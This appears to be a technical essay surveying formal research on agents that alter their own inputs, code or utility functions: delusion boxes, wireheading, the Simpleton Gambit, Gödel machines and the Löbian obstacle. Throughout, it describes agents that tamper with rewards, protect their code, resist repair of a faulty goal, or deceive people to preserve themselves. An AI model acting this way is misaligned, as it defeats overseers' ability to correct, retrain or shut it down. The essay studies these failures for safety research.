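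A year before their papers on memory and space-time embedding, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents modelled on AIXI that can alter their own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step t, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d_t for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation x_t, the agent receives

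o_t = d_t(x_t)

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they count as success. Each agent's observations pass through a box that the agent can use to change them. At the start, the box leaves every observation unchanged. It stands for any means an agent might find of changing what it perceives, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

A reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start doing this, at the latest, when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above

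1 / (2 − r̄)

This threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a certain pattern, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the agent could complete the pattern in three steps by using a box that fakes its observations, while reaching the goal without the box takes at least ten. The agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128.

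A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce an easily predicted sequence and stops making mistakes. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace its view of the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns little from observations it has written itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that only this agent behaves as its designers intended.

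*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Later work varied how much of the agent belongs to the environment. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI and describes a range of partly embedded agents and the ways each could get reward by tampering instead of doing its task.

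### Agents that have something to lose

An agent risks nothing by using the box if its code cannot be altered. Ring and Orseau therefore let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, although an imaginary machine outside the world still runs that code. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

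Ring and Orseau then examined a simple case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report a reward of 0. With its original code, the agent can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so it gets the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact. If it knows how its environment works, it therefore behaves just like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly, but they argue this only for the simple case.

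A survival agent may be too cautious to learn much. In one environment, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step, and then the environment restores it. The agent eventually stops taking that action and never tries it again, so it would not find out if the action became safe.

The other agents also have reasons to protect their code. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for danger means receiving observations it may fail to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent needs its code intact to keep learning, but survival alone gives it no new knowledge.

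*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a reward-maximising AI that could overwrite the memory location where its reward is stored. Doing so would give the AI the maximum reward at every step, but only until someone switched it off or repaired the reward. The paper argues that even the prospect of doing this in future would therefore give the AI strong reasons to preserve itself and deceive people.

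### The Simpleton Gambit

A reward-seeking agent doesn't always protect its code. In a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can read the agent's code and may respond to it. The agent receives an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. It will get more reward than it could earn any other way, but only if it turns itself into a simpleton that takes some default action forever after.

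LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent maximising utility would accept an offer to trade its intelligence for more utility, since intelligence is only a means to that end. But the agent may wrongly believe the offer is genuine. Suppose a genuine offer gives a utility of 1 at every step, a false one gives 0, and the agent would otherwise average 0.8. It should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 80% likely to be genuine. If it overestimates that probability and accepts a false offer, it can no longer correct the mistake.

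### Self-modification as an action

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a more general model in which every action includes a choice about the agent's future self. When an agent can modify its policy, its action at step t is

a_t = (w_t, π_{t+1})

where w_t is what it does in the world and π_{t+1} is the policy that will choose its next action. When it can modify its goal, it selects a new utility function u_{t+1} instead, and its later versions act to maximise that. An agent leaves itself unchanged by selecting the policy or utility function it already has.

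Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification here. A policy specifies how to act after every possible history, so an agent's behaviour can change with experience while its policy stays the same. But the model can represent physical damage. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes how it acts from then on.

They distinguish three ways of valuing an action:

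Hedonistic: Q(a_t) = E[u_{t+1} + γ V(π)]

Ignorant: Q(a_t) = E[u_t + γ V(π)]

Realistic: Q(a_t) = E[u_t + γ V(π_{t+1})]

Q is the value of the action, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. V is the value of everything that happens afterwards if the agent follows the policy in brackets. The hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have afterwards, while the ignorant and realistic agents always use their current one. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its current policy whatever it does to itself, while the realistic agent accounts for the policy it will actually follow.

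### Three robots with the same choices

Suppose a robot sorts parcels for two steps, and the first step is its only chance to choose how to work. Its original utility function measures how well it sorts, and there is no discounting.

- If it works steadily, it earns 0.5 now and 0.8 at the second step.
- If it runs its computer too hot, it earns 0.7 now, but the heat ruins its policy and it earns 0 at the second step.
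- If it rewrites its utility function to return 1 whatever happens, it earns only 0.1 now by the original measure. It then stands still and earns 0.

The three agents value these choices as follows.

| Choice | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work steadily | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Overheat | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 |
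| Rewrite the goal | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal, the ignorant one overheats its computer, and the realistic one works steadily. Only the realistic robot calculates values that match what its designers would get from each choice.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent can combine any action in the world with any modification, so an ignorant agent is indifferent to damaging itself and may do so by accident. In the example, however, the damage is a side effect of working faster, as it could be on real hardware, so the ignorant robot has a reason to choose the damaging action.

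Everitt and colleagues prove that for a hedonistic agent, setting its utility to 1 forever is always optimal. They illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function, after which it no longer needs to win. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive with its new utility function, much like Ring and Orseau's survival agent.

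### The theorem about realistic agents

The realistic chess player wouldn't submit that command, because its future self would stop trying to win and so score worse by the current utility function. Everitt and colleagues' main theorem makes this precise. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy π₁, then after any history h that can arise,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where π_t is whatever policy the agent has by then and Q₁ measures value by the original utility function. In other words, the modified agent's next action is always as good, by the original standard, as the one its first policy would have taken. It may still change itself, for instance to run faster, as long as the change doesn't make its actions worse.

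The proof goes forward one step at a time. If a new policy would act badly after even one observation, it has a lower expected value than a policy that always acts well, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. An agent that picks the best action will therefore never select the worse policy.

This theorem doesn't rule out a delusion box. A realistic chess player whose utility is its reward might keep its utility function but alter the chess program so that it always reports a win.

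A realistic agent may also protect a goal that its designers got wrong, since changing the goal would reduce utility as currently measured. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a possible remedy, which is to convert the goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates. This works for goals that assign no value to their own preservation. If the new goal also makes no other difference to how the world behaves, the agent otherwise acts as it would have under the original goal.

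### Which assumptions a hardware fault breaks

The theorem assumes that the agent can deliberately make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues chose this as the most demanding case, so the result also covers agents with fewer options, including those limited by a fault. The theorem doesn't cover policy changes that the agent didn't select, such as those caused by a cosmic ray or another program.

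Perfect planning is a second assumption. If the processor miscalculates while comparing actions, the agent may select a worse one, including a bad modification.

The theorem also requires modifications to do exactly what the agent expects. In the model, the policy the agent selects is the one that will run. On real hardware, a bit flip during the rewrite could install a different policy, and Rowhammer could alter the policy through what the agent took to be an ordinary memory access. A realistic agent is in the same position as an ignorant one with respect to any physical effect it doesn't know about. Everitt and colleagues say that an important next step for the theory is to let agents learn what their modifications do.

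The final assumption is that the agent's utility and observations can depend on its actions in the world but not on the modifications themselves. Everitt and colleagues consider this reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The Simpleton Gambit violates it because the environment rewards the agent for changing its code. Side channels could also violate it, since a new program may use a different amount of power or take longer to run, and a sensor could detect the difference.

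A fault in the stored utility function could be especially hard to undo. A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function, so after such a fault it would judge a proposed repair by the damaged function and might resist the repair.

### Small errors that grow

Real agents also make mistakes in planning when their hardware works properly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to Everitt and colleagues' theorem if the agent's choices are only nearly optimal. They suppose that the initial agent's expected total utility is within ε of the best possible, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

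min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most utility any agent could get, so an agent that loses that much has become useless by its original standard.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. If a modification causes a loss of δ at step t, the initial agent counts it as only γ^(t−1) × δ. An agent that can be wrong by ε today may therefore accept a much larger loss later. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss reaches 1 after about 460 steps and its maximum of 100 after about 917. With γ = 0.9, it can reach its maximum of 10 after about 67 steps.

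These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every such agent will deteriorate this badly. They also note that the losses hardly matter to someone who discounts the future as the agent does. The losses matter to designers who care about the long term and used discounting only to make planning easier.

Mistaken knowledge, by contrast, causes a limited loss, however long the agent runs. If an agent plans perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.2 out of a possible 100. With prediction errors of the same size, it could lose up to about 18, which is a lot, but this limit doesn't rise with time either. Because the agent plans perfectly according to its own slightly wrong beliefs, it has no reason to select a successor that would do worse by them.

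A processor that occasionally miscalculates could be more dangerous than one that always works from slightly wrong numbers, because the miscalculations affect which actions the agent chooses. Repeated bit flips in the agent's stored knowledge would be a different problem, since the error could grow with each flip. Tětek and colleagues' model doesn't include such flips. It treats the agent as separate from its environment and represents self-modification by special actions. They point out that it may be impossible to define self-modification for a truly embedded agent.

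### Testing a change or proving it safe

Existing systems that improve themselves usually rely on tests. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps editing a program until it passes the visible tests, deciding on each change from limited evidence. According to the paper, a system that modifies itself is still guaranteed to learn from a finite amount of data only if there is a limit on the complexity of the predictors it can become.

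A change that an agent makes to itself can improve its performance now but make it harder to correct later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an agent can expand its own capacity without limit, what it learns from a finite amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalise to new situations. The agent could still pass its current tests after losing the ability to learn from its overseers.

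An agent might avoid these problems by changing itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described such an agent. A Gödel machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment and another that searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only after proving a "target theorem", which states that

utility if it makes the switch now > utility if it keeps searching

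The rewrite can change any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. A new utility function has to be better when measured by the old one, as it does for Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

If a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is the best available in the sense that waiting would be worse. The theorem it must prove before a rewrite counts every better rewrite it might find later as part of the value of waiting. The proof also accounts for everything the new version will do, including its later rewrites. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine could still use a delusion box, since proving that an action increases utility doesn't make the utility function a good one.

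### The machine's axioms about its hardware

A Gödel machine needs axioms about its hardware as well as its environment, rewards and initial state. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a processor stores the address of its next instruction in 64 bits. The axiom is that this address increases by 1 at each step unless it would overflow or another bit signals a jump. This expresses the assumption of faithful execution in a form the machine can use in proofs.

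A bit flip would make such an axiom false and, worse, could introduce a contradiction into the machine's proofs. The machine can read part of its own storage and add what it finds to a proof as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to discover its result. After a flip, the stored bits might contradict what the hardware axioms imply. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could in principle prove the target theorem for a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem would not prevent this, because it assumes consistency.

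Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware is prone to error and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should reason about its hardware with probabilities. A surprising observation then need not cause a contradiction, but the machine can prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. Someone would also have to supply the error probabilities, which would be difficult for Rowhammer because they depend on the program that is running.

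### The Löbian obstacle

Proving a rewrite safe is hard even on perfect hardware. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a safe default action and an untrusted program, the suggester, that proposes alternatives. Each proposal comes with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the check fails.

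People can see that this design does at least as well as the default, provided that whatever the verifier's axioms prove is true. Now suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a new version of the same design. It doesn't know which actions the new version will take, only that each will come with a valid proof or be the default. To conclude that those actions will be good, it needs the principle

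if the new version's axioms prove a statement, the statement is true

If the old and new versions use the same axioms, the agent can't have this principle. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", it implies that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this kind can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, a more general result from 1955, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S also proves S. In Fallenstein and Soares' model, the agent would prove that the new version's default action is no better than any other action, whether or not that is true.

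Without the principle, the agent can't use this argument to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also affects Gödel machines. For a Gödel machine, doing nothing amounts to rewriting itself into an identical machine. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, and if they are, the identical machine might accept any proposal, even the best possible one. The machine therefore can't prove that a particular rewrite is strictly better than doing nothing. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds for any rewrite whose target theorem the machine does prove, but such a proof may be much harder to find than it first appears.

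### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in future versions causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

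An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this by pressing the button, because it can't justify waiting. The Löbian obstacle blocks this bad rewrite as well as good ones. A satisfactory solution would have to allow the good rewrites without bringing back the paradox. An earlier attempt to replace proofs with probabilities ran into almost the same paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One is to give each version slightly weaker axioms than its predecessor. If T₀ is ZFC and each theory T_{n+1} adds the principle that whatever T_n proves is true, an agent that starts with T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆. After seven such rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another by the same argument.

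The other solution uses an infinite series of theories, each of which trusts the next only on statements that a computer can check for any given number of steps, such as "up to step n, the AI does not destroy the world". Claims about discounted utility can also take this form if the utilities and discount factors are computable. An agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares consider this solution more promising but regard a fully satisfying one as an open problem.

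### The hardware premise in every successor

Fallenstein and Soares' model does allow for a failure of the boundary between agent and environment. The value of adopting a new policy π′ is

P(∗) × U(∗) + Σ P(o) × U(o, π′(o))

where ∗ means that the next step won't consist of receiving an observation and carrying out the policy's chosen action. The sum covers every observation o the agent might receive if the boundary holds. A severe hardware fault could count as ∗. Suppose the new policy is worth 0.9 if the boundary holds and nothing if it fails, and the old default is worth 0.85. The rewrite is an improvement only if P(∗) is below about 5.6%.

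P(∗) in the proof comes from the agent's model of the world, and the rest of the formula assumes that the new version's code will run as written. That version makes the same assumption when it justifies its own successor, unless it has learned something new about the hardware. A false hardware axiom can therefore pass from one version to the next even if every proof is valid. A successor on a different computer needs new axioms about that computer, which the agent has to get from measurements or from the computer's designer.
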